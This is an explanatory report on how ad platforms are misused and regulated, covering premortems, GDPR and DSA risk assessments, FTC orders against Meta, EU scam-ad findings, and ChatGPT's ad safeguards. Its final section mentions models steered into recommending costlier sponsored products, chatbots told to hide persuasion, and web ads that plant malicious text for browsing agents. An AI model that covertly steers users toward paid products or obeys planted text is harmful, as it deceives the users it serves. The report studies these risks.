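As an invented example, suppose a new feature has ten serious misuses. An ordinary review finds four, the firm acts on half of those, and two-thirds of its fixes work. The firm then prevents 4 × ½ × ⅔, or about 1.3 of the ten. If a premortem raised the number found by 30%, and all the extra findings were valid, the firm would prevent about 1.7. If it skipped the premortem but acted on everything its ordinary review found, it would prevent about 2.7.

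Almost all the experiments measure the first term. Very few measure the others, and their results are mixed. In Gandhi's studies, people who did a premortem took no more action than those who didn't. In another experiment, 52 Army cadets carried out six timed field exercises. Their teams committed fewer fouls, and took no longer, when they had checked their plans with a premortem instead of the standard military method. Fouls are a real outcome, but they show up within minutes, and the people who make the plan suffer from its faults, whereas a platform that harms somebody with a customer list may never hear about it.

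No published study seems to compare products whose makers used any of these methods with similar products whose makers didn't. A large platform could run one fairly easily, because it launches dozens of features a year and already assigns users to different versions at random. It could run a full abusability test on a randomly chosen half of the features, then compare the two halves a year later on complaints, emergency fixes and money lost to fraud. It would have to adjust for how much each team looks for abuse, since teams that look harder also tend to record more of it.

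### Objections

People who have to use these methods often say that they turn into form-filling. For example, a team goes through the six letters of STRIDE and writes "not applicable" for four of them. The complaint is partly fair, but the harms in question were mostly familiar, and a list helps people remember familiar harms. The method becomes a problem when completing the form counts as success. If each row ends in a test that can fail, as in the customer list example, the team can't complete it just by writing a sentence.

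Another problem is that ethics staff usually can't stop a launch, and a method for finding misuse doesn't change that. A firm can change it by deciding beforehand that a feature won't launch while certain tests fail, and by naming the person who may grant an exception. That person will sometimes give in, but the firm will have a signed record of the decision, which most firms now can't produce after a scandal. Several laws require written assessments for a similar reason.

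Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, worried that the results might leak and undermine support for a strategy, or that some participants would use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. Their solution was to hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without writing anything down. People surely speak more freely that way, but it's a bad approach for a firm that may harm the public, because nobody can later check whether the firm knew of the risk, though its lawyers may see that as an advantage.

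The most serious objection to these methods is that a team can list only the attackers it can imagine. Boyarskaya and colleagues distinguish "wicked" problems such as unfairness, which are hard to define, from more tangible ones such as people gaming an algorithm for personal gain. The methods are much better suited to the tangible kind. Techniques change all the time, but the same kinds of people keep using them, such as those who want money, revenge, or to keep somebody out of a building. A team can list these people without knowing which techniques they will use.

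Firms will not foresee every kind of abuser. In 2012, nobody would have predicted that party officials would use targeted ads to deceive their own leader, as Labour officials reportedly did to Jeremy Corbyn. The most robust safeguards also work against abusers nobody anticipated. A rule that every ad must reach at least 1,000 people, written to stop violent people from targeting a former partner, would have stopped the officials too.

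## What must firms assess by law, and how well do they do it?

European law requires many firms to assess how their products might affect people, though no law requires a firm to hold a premortem. In the United States, a regulator can impose a similar duty to assess on one company at a time, as the FTC did with Facebook.

### Impact assessments under data protection law

Since May 2018, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required organisations to assess the impact before using personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The article lists three such uses: automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects on people, such as refusing them a loan; large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records; and large-scale monitoring of public places.

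The assessment must describe what the organisation will do with the data, judge whether it needs the data for that purpose, estimate the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. Where appropriate, the organisation must also ask the people affected for their views. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the national data protection authority before going ahead.

If the platform in the previous section wanted to launch customer lists in Europe today, it would probably have to carry out an assessment, even if it argued that a shoe ad has no serious effect on anybody. Guidance that European regulators issued in 2017 generally calls for an assessment when a project shows two of nine warning signs. Customer lists show at least two, because they match data from different organisations and do so on a large scale. The platform would also have to say whether it needs to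 match lists against phone numbers that people gave only for security, which Facebook did and would have found hard to justify.

The main weakness is that the organisation decides for itself whether the risk is high, and it doesn't have to publish its assessment. Outsiders therefore tend to learn about a poor assessment only after something has gone wrong. The maximum fine for breaking Article 35 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

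In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed changing Article 35 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Each national authority had published its own list of uses that need an assessment. The proposal would replace these with one EU-wide list, add a list of uses that don't need an assessment, and introduce a standard template. It needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments to become law. A template would make assessments easier to compare, but also easier to complete without thinking.

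### Yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The DSA goes further than the GDPR, but its assessment duty covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic" risks every year, and also before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. There are four kinds:

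- the spread of illegal content, including fraudulent ads
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being

The law never defines systemic risk and relies on this list instead, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. The law's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, emphasise content that spreads rapidly and widely. A scam ad that reaches millions clearly qualifies as a systemic risk, and a feature that lets thousands of men target ads at their former partners might, even though a single such ad would not.

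Platforms must assess possible harms before anyone is hurt. For fundamental rights, for example, they have to assess "actual or foreseeable" harm, according to *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), which proposes a method for doing so. They also have to consider whether their own systems could cause harm. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) lists the systems the law names, which include recommendation systems, content moderation, data practices and "systems for selecting and presenting advertisements", a category that covers ad delivery as well as targeting.

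Article 35 of the DSA obliges the platform to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, which can include changes to its advertising system. The platform pays an independent auditor to check its compliance once a year. If the auditor finds a fault, the platform has to correct it, report on the correction and undergo another evaluation, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). The platform must also publish its risk assessment and the audit, though it may leave out confidential information.

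### Targeting that EU law bans

Some targeting is illegal in the EU however carefully a platform has assessed it. Article 26 of the DSA bans platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 28 bans them from showing ads based on profiling to anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor. These bans apply to all but the smallest platforms.

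The ban on profiling minors applies even if the advertiser has done no profiling. If a shop targets everybody in Ireland, and the platform shows the ad to a 15-year-old because its software predicts she will click, the platform has profiled her. The law still allows the platform to show her an ad that matches the page she is reading.

It is less clear whether the ban covers proxies for sensitive data, such as an interest in the film *The Breakfast Club*, which Facebook assigned mainly to Black users. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about officials' declarations of their private interests, that information counts as sensitive if somebody could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. By that reasoning, a strong proxy for race might also fall under the ban, though a platform could reply that a statistical association doesn't reveal anything about a particular user.

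The bans also have gaps. Article 26 covers online platforms, which publish what their users post, so it doesn't cover ad auctions on an ordinary recipe website. The GDPR applies there, but it regulates the use of sensitive data without banning ads targeted with it outright. The DSA doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a child who gave a false age may still see profiled ads.

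The EU has had stricter rules for political ads since October 2025. Platforms can target these ads with personal data only if the user provided the data and explicitly agreed to this use, and they can't use sensitive data to profile people. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. That prevents campaigns from using targeted ads on their platforms to discourage opponents' supporters from voting, but it also deprives small parties that had done nothing wrong of a cheap way to reach voters.

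### Orders against single companies in the United States

No US federal law requires firms in general to assess risks in this way, although several states, starting with Virginia, require companies to assess their targeted advertising. The federal government mainly requires such assessments through orders against individual companies.

The most demanding order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to settle charges that it had deceived users about their control over their data and so broken a 2012 order. It also agreed to 20 years of new rules. According to the FTC, Facebook must review the privacy effects of every new or modified product, service or practice before putting it into use, and document its decisions.

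The order requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company is complying with its privacy programme, and he could personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certificate. Every two years an independent assessor evaluates the programme, and must gather and test evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers claim. Guidehouse, the firm that checked Meta's compliance with the housing ads settlement, had much less evidence because it worked from totals that Meta supplied. The order also bans Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if people gave them for security purposes.

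These duties cover only privacy. An ad tool that made scams more convincing could pass the review if it handled personal data properly.

The assessor's work led to a dispute that is still going on. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order, citing "several gaps and weaknesses" the assessor had found. MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reports that the changes would have barred Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses, and from using minors' data for ad targeting or algorithms. A ban on launches might hurt Meta more than a fine, because the company depends on constant releases.

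Meta asked the federal court that had approved the settlement to stop the FTC, rather than answering the agency's case, and argued that only the court could change the terms. Judge Timothy Kelly held that he had no jurisdiction over the terms because they were part of an FTC order, not his own. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in May 2025. *United States v. Facebook, Inc* (2025) explains that the detailed terms were attached to the order Kelly signed, and that he had treated them as part of it in his opinion at the time. The appeals court sent the case back to him without deciding whether the FTC could tighten the terms.

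Both sides have a reasonable argument. Meta accepted the terms as a package, and a company has less reason to settle if the regulator can add to the deal later. The government replied in April 2026 that Meta had negotiated knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, subject to review by an appeals court (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). In November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC proposed acting on the assessor's findings, the two sides were still arguing about who could decide. Meta's lawyer told Kelly that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

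States can move faster by suing over what a company has told the public. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about its privacy practices, including statements made after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That is five times the FTC's penalty, but a penalty for false statements doesn't by itself make a company assess the risks of its next product.

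### Who carries out the review?

Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and until recently people did almost all of this work. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). According to internal documents, under the new process a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met these requirements, then launches. People review a project if it involves new risks or if the team asks for their opinion. Previously, reviewers had to approve any update before it could reach billions of users.

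Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit them. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are not obviously low-risk.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the story soon afterwards. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the software applied rules that people had written in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and sent anything the rules didn't cover to a person.

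His account and NPR's can both be true. If people write the rules and software applies them, people have decided how to treat familiar risks, but nobody may have looked at the particular product. This works well for deleting data on time, which software does more reliably than a tired reviewer, but badly for misuse that no rule covers. Facebook's customer lists would probably have passed a review based on the rules of 2012.

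The result also depends on how the product team fills in the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more positive and said automation could cut duplicated work if people oversaw it.

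A small random audit of the automated decisions is a weak safeguard against rare mistakes. As an invented example, suppose that Meta carries out 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them, and that one automated approval in 1,000 misses a serious misuse, which makes 27 dangerous launches a year. If auditors checked a random 2% of the automated approvals (540), they would have a 58% chance of finding none of the 27, even if they recognised every misuse they saw. They would do better to check the launches that reach the most people or give advertisers new powers.

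Meta has gone ahead with the change. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to the compliance blog Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff that technology could now handle routine processes. In March 2026 Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI now does "a first pass" while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and serious problems. Protti wants manual review to be the fallback.

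Protti makes a good point about timing. The software scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them, and ethics staff have long complained that teams consult them too late to change anything. Protti also says the new system produces dramatically better outcomes, but gives no figures, such as how many problems it caught or missed. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for EPIC by Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), argues that AI isn't suited to the task and that the change puts profit first. The first claim is hard to judge without figures on missed problems.

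Meta's European operations could provide a direct estimate of what its review software misses. According to the documents NPR obtained, decisions about products and data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. If people there still review products that the software has approved for the rest of the world, Meta could count how often they demand a change.

### The test case: scam ads in Europe

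On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that Meta had broken the DSA by failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. The Commission, which enforces the law against the largest platforms, had opened its investigation in April 2024. It found that millions of these ads had been seen billions of times in the EU.

Part of the Commission's case is that Meta didn't properly estimate the likelihood and severity of the risk, or sufficiently assess tactics that scammers use repeatedly. It gives the example of ads that use a fake or manipulated video or picture to suggest that a public figure made money from an investment. Meta almost certainly had relevant information, since the internal documents that Reuters reported on include its own worldwide estimates of scam ads.

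Meta's yearly assessments listed scam ads as a risk, and that risk stayed largely the same through the first four. The Commission says Meta failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting the ads.

Thirteen consumer groups in the network of the European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, found that financial scams were still widespread on Meta's platforms, TikTok and Google, and complained about all three companies in May 2026. According to BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), Meta "rejected" nearly 43% of the ads the groups flagged, evidently meaning that it turned down the reports. The groups chose which ads to flag, so the figure doesn't show how Meta treats the average report. BEUC wants the European Commission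 to investigate TikTok and Google as well.

The Commission suggested several remedies. Meta could:

- verify who is behind the ads it shows
- let users report large numbers of suspected scams easily
- use the best available research on scammers' tactics in its assessments
- share warning signs with banks and other trusted organisations before people lose money
- train its human reviewers better and give them more resources
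- do more to find scam ads itself, before and after they run

The best evidence is for verifying advertisers, which cut scam ads in Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore. But if Meta did this only for ads in the EU, some of the harm would probably move to countries with weaker rules, as it did in the Taiwanese case.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or nearly $10 billion based on 2024 revenue.

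The size of the fine matters because Meta has weighed expected fines of up to $1 billion against its revenue from scam ads, which is about $7 billion a year worldwide for the riskiest ones. If a fifth of that came from the EU (an invented share), four years of these ads would have earned Meta about $5.6 billion there. The maximum fine would take all of that, but a $1 billion fine would take about 18%. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, against X in December 2025, was only €120 million, but it concerned transparency and misleading design, so it is a poor guide to the fine for failing to deal with a known risk.

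### Foresight or paperwork?

Researchers have trouble comparing the published assessments. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed the reports of eight platforms, released between August 2024 and January 2025, and found no official guidance on how to carry out the assessment. Facebook and Instagram share a method because Meta owns both, but every other platform has its own. A reader therefore can't tell whether TikTok has a smaller problem with scams than YouTube or just measured it differently.

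Approved researchers could check the reports against the platforms' data, which Article 40 of the DSA gives them a right to request for work on systemic risks. *The Great Data Standoff* warns that this is difficult in practice, partly because the idea of systemic risk is so broad.

Meta named the risk of scam ads in its assessments, but according to the Commission little changed for years. This suggests that identifying the risk was easier than reducing it. Similarly, staff inside firms often knew about a harm but lacked the authority to act on it. An assessment that a company writes about itself, and whose auditor it pays, won't give staff that authority.

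A written record can help a regulator even if the firm ignores it. After four reports that list scam ads, Meta can't plausibly call the harm unforeseen, and the Commission didn't need leaked documents to show that. But because the reports record what a firm knew, its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. The Commission's case counters this by treating a poor assessment as a breach in itself. If that part of the finding still stands after Meta replies, vague reports will become risky too.

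Nobody has shown that compulsory assessments reduce harm. A fair test would compare the same harm in places with and without the requirement. The DSA has made this possible, since it applies in Europe but not America and Facebook's ad system runs in both. The comparison would be imperfect, because scammers also choose countries by language, wealth and how easily people there can move money.

Regulators could make the assessments more useful by requiring firms to include numbers. The settlement over housing ads set numerical targets, which had loopholes but changed who saw the ads. For scam ads, a firm could have trained reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 ad impressions every year. If 2% were deceptive, the sample would contain about 200, give or take 27, so the reviewers could easily detect a fall to 100 the following year. A small academic team has already sorted more than 32,000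 Facebook ads by hand, so Meta could afford to do this.

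## What safeguards surround advertising in AI assistants?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, 15 years after Korolova published her attack on Facebook's ad tools. By then, OpenAI could study a long public record of how such tools go wrong. Its safeguards close several of the old loopholes, but others are still open, and conversation creates some new ones.

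### Which assistants carry ads

In January OpenAI announced its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, at the bottom of answers for free users and for subscribers to Go, which costs $8 a month (Fortune, 2026). More expensive plans have no ads. In May OpenAI let American businesses of all sizes buy ads through a self-service site, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*, and in August it expanded ads to 31 European countries. By 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

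Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. It extended the ads to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app.

Anthropic has refused to put ads in its assistant, Claude. It has promised that Claude will show no sponsored links beside conversations and that advertisers will not influence its replies, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Refusing ads is also a selling point. Snyder, a lawyer at the advertising industry body NAI, notes that OpenAI's biggest competitors ran Super Bowl commercials presenting ads as a threat to the integrity of chatbots.

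### What conversation adds

Facebook has to infer from people's behaviour that they want to take up running. A man who asks ChatGPT for a training plan may mention that he is 52, has bad knees, lost his job in March and can spend $80 on shoes. He probably wouldn't put most of that in a profile, and he is sharing it while he decides what to buy.

ChatGPT chooses ads using the subject and apparent purpose of the current conversation, along with the user's general location and language, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. If users have personalisation turned on, it can also use their past chats, its memories of them, and the ads they have clicked on or hidden. OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the EU or Switzerland at first, and PPC Land reports that it promised to ask Europeans to opt in. Those who decline get ads based on the current topic, their general location and their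 device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

OpenAI sells the space in a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, the highest bid × relevance wins, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up:

**price per click = runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance ÷ winner's relevance**

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant what to do with $200,000 from the sale of her late mother's house. The ad auction scores each advertiser by multiplying its bid by its ad's relevance. A bank bids $6 a click with a general ad whose relevance is 0.5, so it scores 3. A fake trading club bids $5 with an ad written for people who have just inherited money. Its relevance is 0.8, so the club scores 4, wins, and pays $3.75 a click. With an ad as general as the bank's, the club would have scored 2.5 and lost.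 The auction favors ads that fit what a user has just confided, and a scammer can write such an ad as easily as a bank can.

An assistant could also put ads inside its advice. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a range of formats from obvious to hidden. ChatGPT's ads are at the obvious end, in a separate block. At the hidden end, an assistant recommends a shoe because an advertiser paid for the recommendation, and gives reasons suited to each user, such as cushioning for a man with bad knees and price for a student. A Facebook ad has a fixed text that other people can see and complain about, but a pitch written for one person may exist only in that person's chat, which would make it very hard for reporters or researchers to collect.

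### Do people notice ads inside answers?

The models themselves are a weak safeguard. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The follow-up found that adding a request for a table, roughly 20 words long, stopped twelve models from recommending the sponsored option. This helps only people who would ask for a table anyway or who already suspect they are being steered.

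Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, describe their experiment with a chatbot that worked personalised ads into its answers. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. Self-reports probably understate the effect, because people can't report the influence of ads they didn't notice. Labelling ads doesn't fully solve the problem. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites research in which users often failed to recognise ads in a chatbot's answers even when the answer carried a disclosure.

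A label's effect seems to depend a good deal on what it says. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Beforehand, some saw a label saying it was an AI, some saw a notice that it intended to persuade them, and the rest saw neither. The notice about intent reduced persuasion. The AI label gave people almost no new information, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to a chatbot.

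The more useful notice was also easier to miss. Afterwards, 79.1% of the people shown it remembered it, compared with 97.8% for the AI label. Memory is an imperfect measure, because 29.5% of the people shown no label reported seeing one. Still, if a fifth of users miss a notice before a short chat, more will probably miss one they see every day.

There is less evidence on how much personalisation adds. Tappin and colleagues measured the gain from tailoring messages to people's demographics and psychology. A conversation supplies much more detail about a person, which might increase the gain, or might add little if a good general argument is already nearly as persuasive.

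A firm that wants to bring ads closer to its answers could test the effect before launch with the design of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). Participants choose a book through ordinary search or through a chatbot. Some versions of the chatbot only list sponsored books first, while others try to persuade people to choose them, either openly or with instructions to hide the persuasion. The researchers record whether people pick a sponsored book and whether they can identify which books the chatbot promoted. They also offer people $1 instead of the book, because someone who was persuaded to choose a book they don't want should take the dollar.

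### What OpenAI's safeguards cover

OpenAI's main commitments are:

- Ads carry a label, appear apart from the answer, and run on separate systems from the model that writes it.
- No ads appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics, and political ads are banned.
- Accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s see no ads.
- OpenAI never sells conversations, and advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.
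- Users can turn off personalisation, delete the data used for ads, or accept fewer free messages in return for no ads.

Outside AI assistants, targeted advertising has caused harm when advertisers misused the tools, when ads reached a skewed audience, and when data was exposed. The commitments on advertising in AI assistants deal best with data exposure.

| Known problem | OpenAI's safeguard | How far it helps |
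|---|---|---|
| Ads aimed at one person | At least 25,000 matched users on a list | A lot |
| Lists used to exclude a group | Rules on who may use lists and where they come from | Depends on enforcement |
| Ads aimed at people in trouble | Excluded topics | Partly, since debt is not a named topic |
| Ads shown to children | No ads on accounts identified as under 18 | Partly, since some users are logged out |
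| Skewed delivery | None listed | Not at all |
| User data sent to losing bidders | OpenAI picks the ad itself | Almost completely |
| Clicks that give away a secret | Advertisers receive only totals | Little, once somebody clicks |

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires a customer list to match at least 25,000 people. Facebook once accepted lists of 20, and researchers who had singled out individuals recommended a minimum of at least 1,000. Cox (2026) placed a test ad for *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* and found that anyone with five minutes could target ads by phone number or email address, although a list containing a chosen target must also match at least 24,999 other people. The limit is important because spyware companies now use online ads to deliver malware to chosen targets, according to research that Cox also reports, though no one has shown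 them doing so through ChatGPT.

The minimum audience size doesn't apply to exclusion. A landlord with a list of 10,000 Black voters, the size Speicher and colleagues used on Facebook, could not target them with an ad but could use the list to keep them from seeing one. OpenAI has separate rules on who may use lists, and bans rented, scraped and broker-supplied ones, according to CommPRO's *ChatGPT Ads Get Personal with New Custom Audiences*. That ban is hard to enforce because a column of email addresses doesn't show where they came from. OpenAI also usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, which protects the people on it but leaves less evidence for anyone investigating a complaint.

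OpenAI's testers should also check the minimum list size. Ads Manager, where advertisers buy the ads, marks a list as "Exclusion only" if it has fewer than 25,000 matches. A fixed threshold that advertisers can see resembles the rounded totals that leaked phone numbers from Facebook, and the usual remedy is to add random noise to it.

The excluded topics protect somebody who asks about depression but don't clearly protect somebody who asks how to pay this week's rent, and some financial advertisers can now buy ads. Dent found the same weakness in Google's search ads, where a lender could reach desperate borrowers without a personal profile of them.

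To identify children, OpenAI relies on the age a user gives and on a prediction from how they use the account. Advertisers in the United States can also reach people who are not logged in. These people have no account age to check, so OpenAI shows them only ads suitable for all audiences. A 14-year-old who is not logged in can therefore still see ads, but not ones with mature content.

### Who sees the ads

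In August 2026, Emma Lurie and colleagues published the first audit of ChatGPT's ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they held more than 127,000 conversations using 91 simulated accounts that represented people of different incomes and ethnic groups. They collected 3,602 ads, about one for every 35 conversations, and all were clearly separate from the answers.

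Accounts that represented poorer people saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 in the median household income associated with an account, so an income $50,000 higher corresponded to about a third of the odds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the advertisers' targeting, the value the system assigned to different users, or differences between the accounts' conversations. They found no significant difference by race, but had too few accounts to rule one out.

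Seeing more ads does not harm people in the way that not being shown a job ad does. But people with money can already avoid ads by paying for a better plan, and this pattern would widen that gap. We can learn little about the current system from the audit because the system has changed quickly. By August OpenAI had added bidding aimed at purchases and other results, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). Meta's ad delivery became skewed because it predicted who would respond, so a repeat of the audit should compare different kinds of ad, including job ads, shown to the same accounts.

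### What advertisers can still learn

Real-time bidding, common on the web, sends a description of the user to dozens of bidders, so a data broker can collect profiles even from auctions it loses. ChatGPT improves on this by not sharing user descriptions this way.

Privacy is harder to protect once a user clicks an ad. If a company advertises only beside conversations about debt, anyone who clicks has probably been talking about debt, and the company learns who they are as soon as they fill in a form on its site. OpenAI could reduce this risk by requiring ads to run beside a broader range of subjects, but advertisers are paying for ads that match the conversation.

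OpenAI's promise never to sell customer data also doesn't rule out sharing some of it. To advertise its own products, OpenAI gives social networks and large advertising platforms cookie IDs, IP addresses, and hashed email addresses or phone numbers. It may also tell them whether somebody has signed up for the free plan. These partners don't receive conversations, but they can match the identifiers to their own users' accounts, as Meta does with the shoe shop's list.

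### Ways around the separation

OpenAI's separation of ads from answers covers only the ads that OpenAI sells. Assistants increasingly use outside services, such as a flight search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Ads for Agents* confirmed 101,363 addresses offering such services and measured the ads in the results they returned. The model reads those results before it writes its answer, and commercial content in a model's input changes which products it chooses. A company could therefore influence an answer without paying the assistant's maker or appearing in a labelled block. Attackers can also buy ordinary web ads to show malicious text to an AI agent browsing for a user.

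Scammers can reach an AI assistant's users without buying ads, so vetting advertisers doesn't stop all of them. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's unpaid answers, according to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026). A fake shop probably gains more from an assistant's recommendation than from a space marked "sponsored".

### Rules that can change

*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) described the February launch as a test for logged-in adults, with no ads near "sensitive or regulated topics". By May, American advertisers could reach logged-out users. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI allowed some health and finance advertisers in August, and by then its rules had changed four times since March. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had said the limits were for the test, and it still keeps ads away from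 conversations about a user's own health. But users depend on rules that the company can change at any time.

American authorities are examining these safeguards. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York has subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. OpenAI says it is cooperating. The subpoena doesn't show that OpenAI did anything wrong.

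The EU has classed ChatGPT as a large search engine because of its 159 million users, according to Pavlo Doroshenko of the Ukrainian technology site gagadget. That would require OpenAI to assess the risks of its service, including its ads, every year. The Digital Services Act's ban on ads based on sensitive data may not apply, because it covers online platforms and a search engine isn't one, though European privacy law still applies.

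### The case for ads

OpenAI argues that ads pay for a better free service, let more people use capable AI, and help small businesses reach people who want what they sell. Its ad sales were reportedly running at about $100 million a year within six weeks of launch and had reached $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

Ad revenue of $1 billion a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, is less than a dollar per user, against $96 a year for a Go subscription. Many users see no ads, so the figure is higher for those who do, but in August it was still only a small part of what a Go subscriber pays. The case for ads rested mostly on what they might earn later, which creates pressure to show more of them and target them more precisely. OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for the time people spend on ChatGPT, but an ad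 business earns more when people chat more.

In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. The low dismissal rate is ambiguous, since people also don't dismiss ads they haven't noticed. Free users' decisions to accept lower message limits to avoid ads are better evidence of what people think of them. If OpenAI published how many users make that choice, and how many later switch back, outsiders could judge whether free users consider higher message limits worth seeing ads for.
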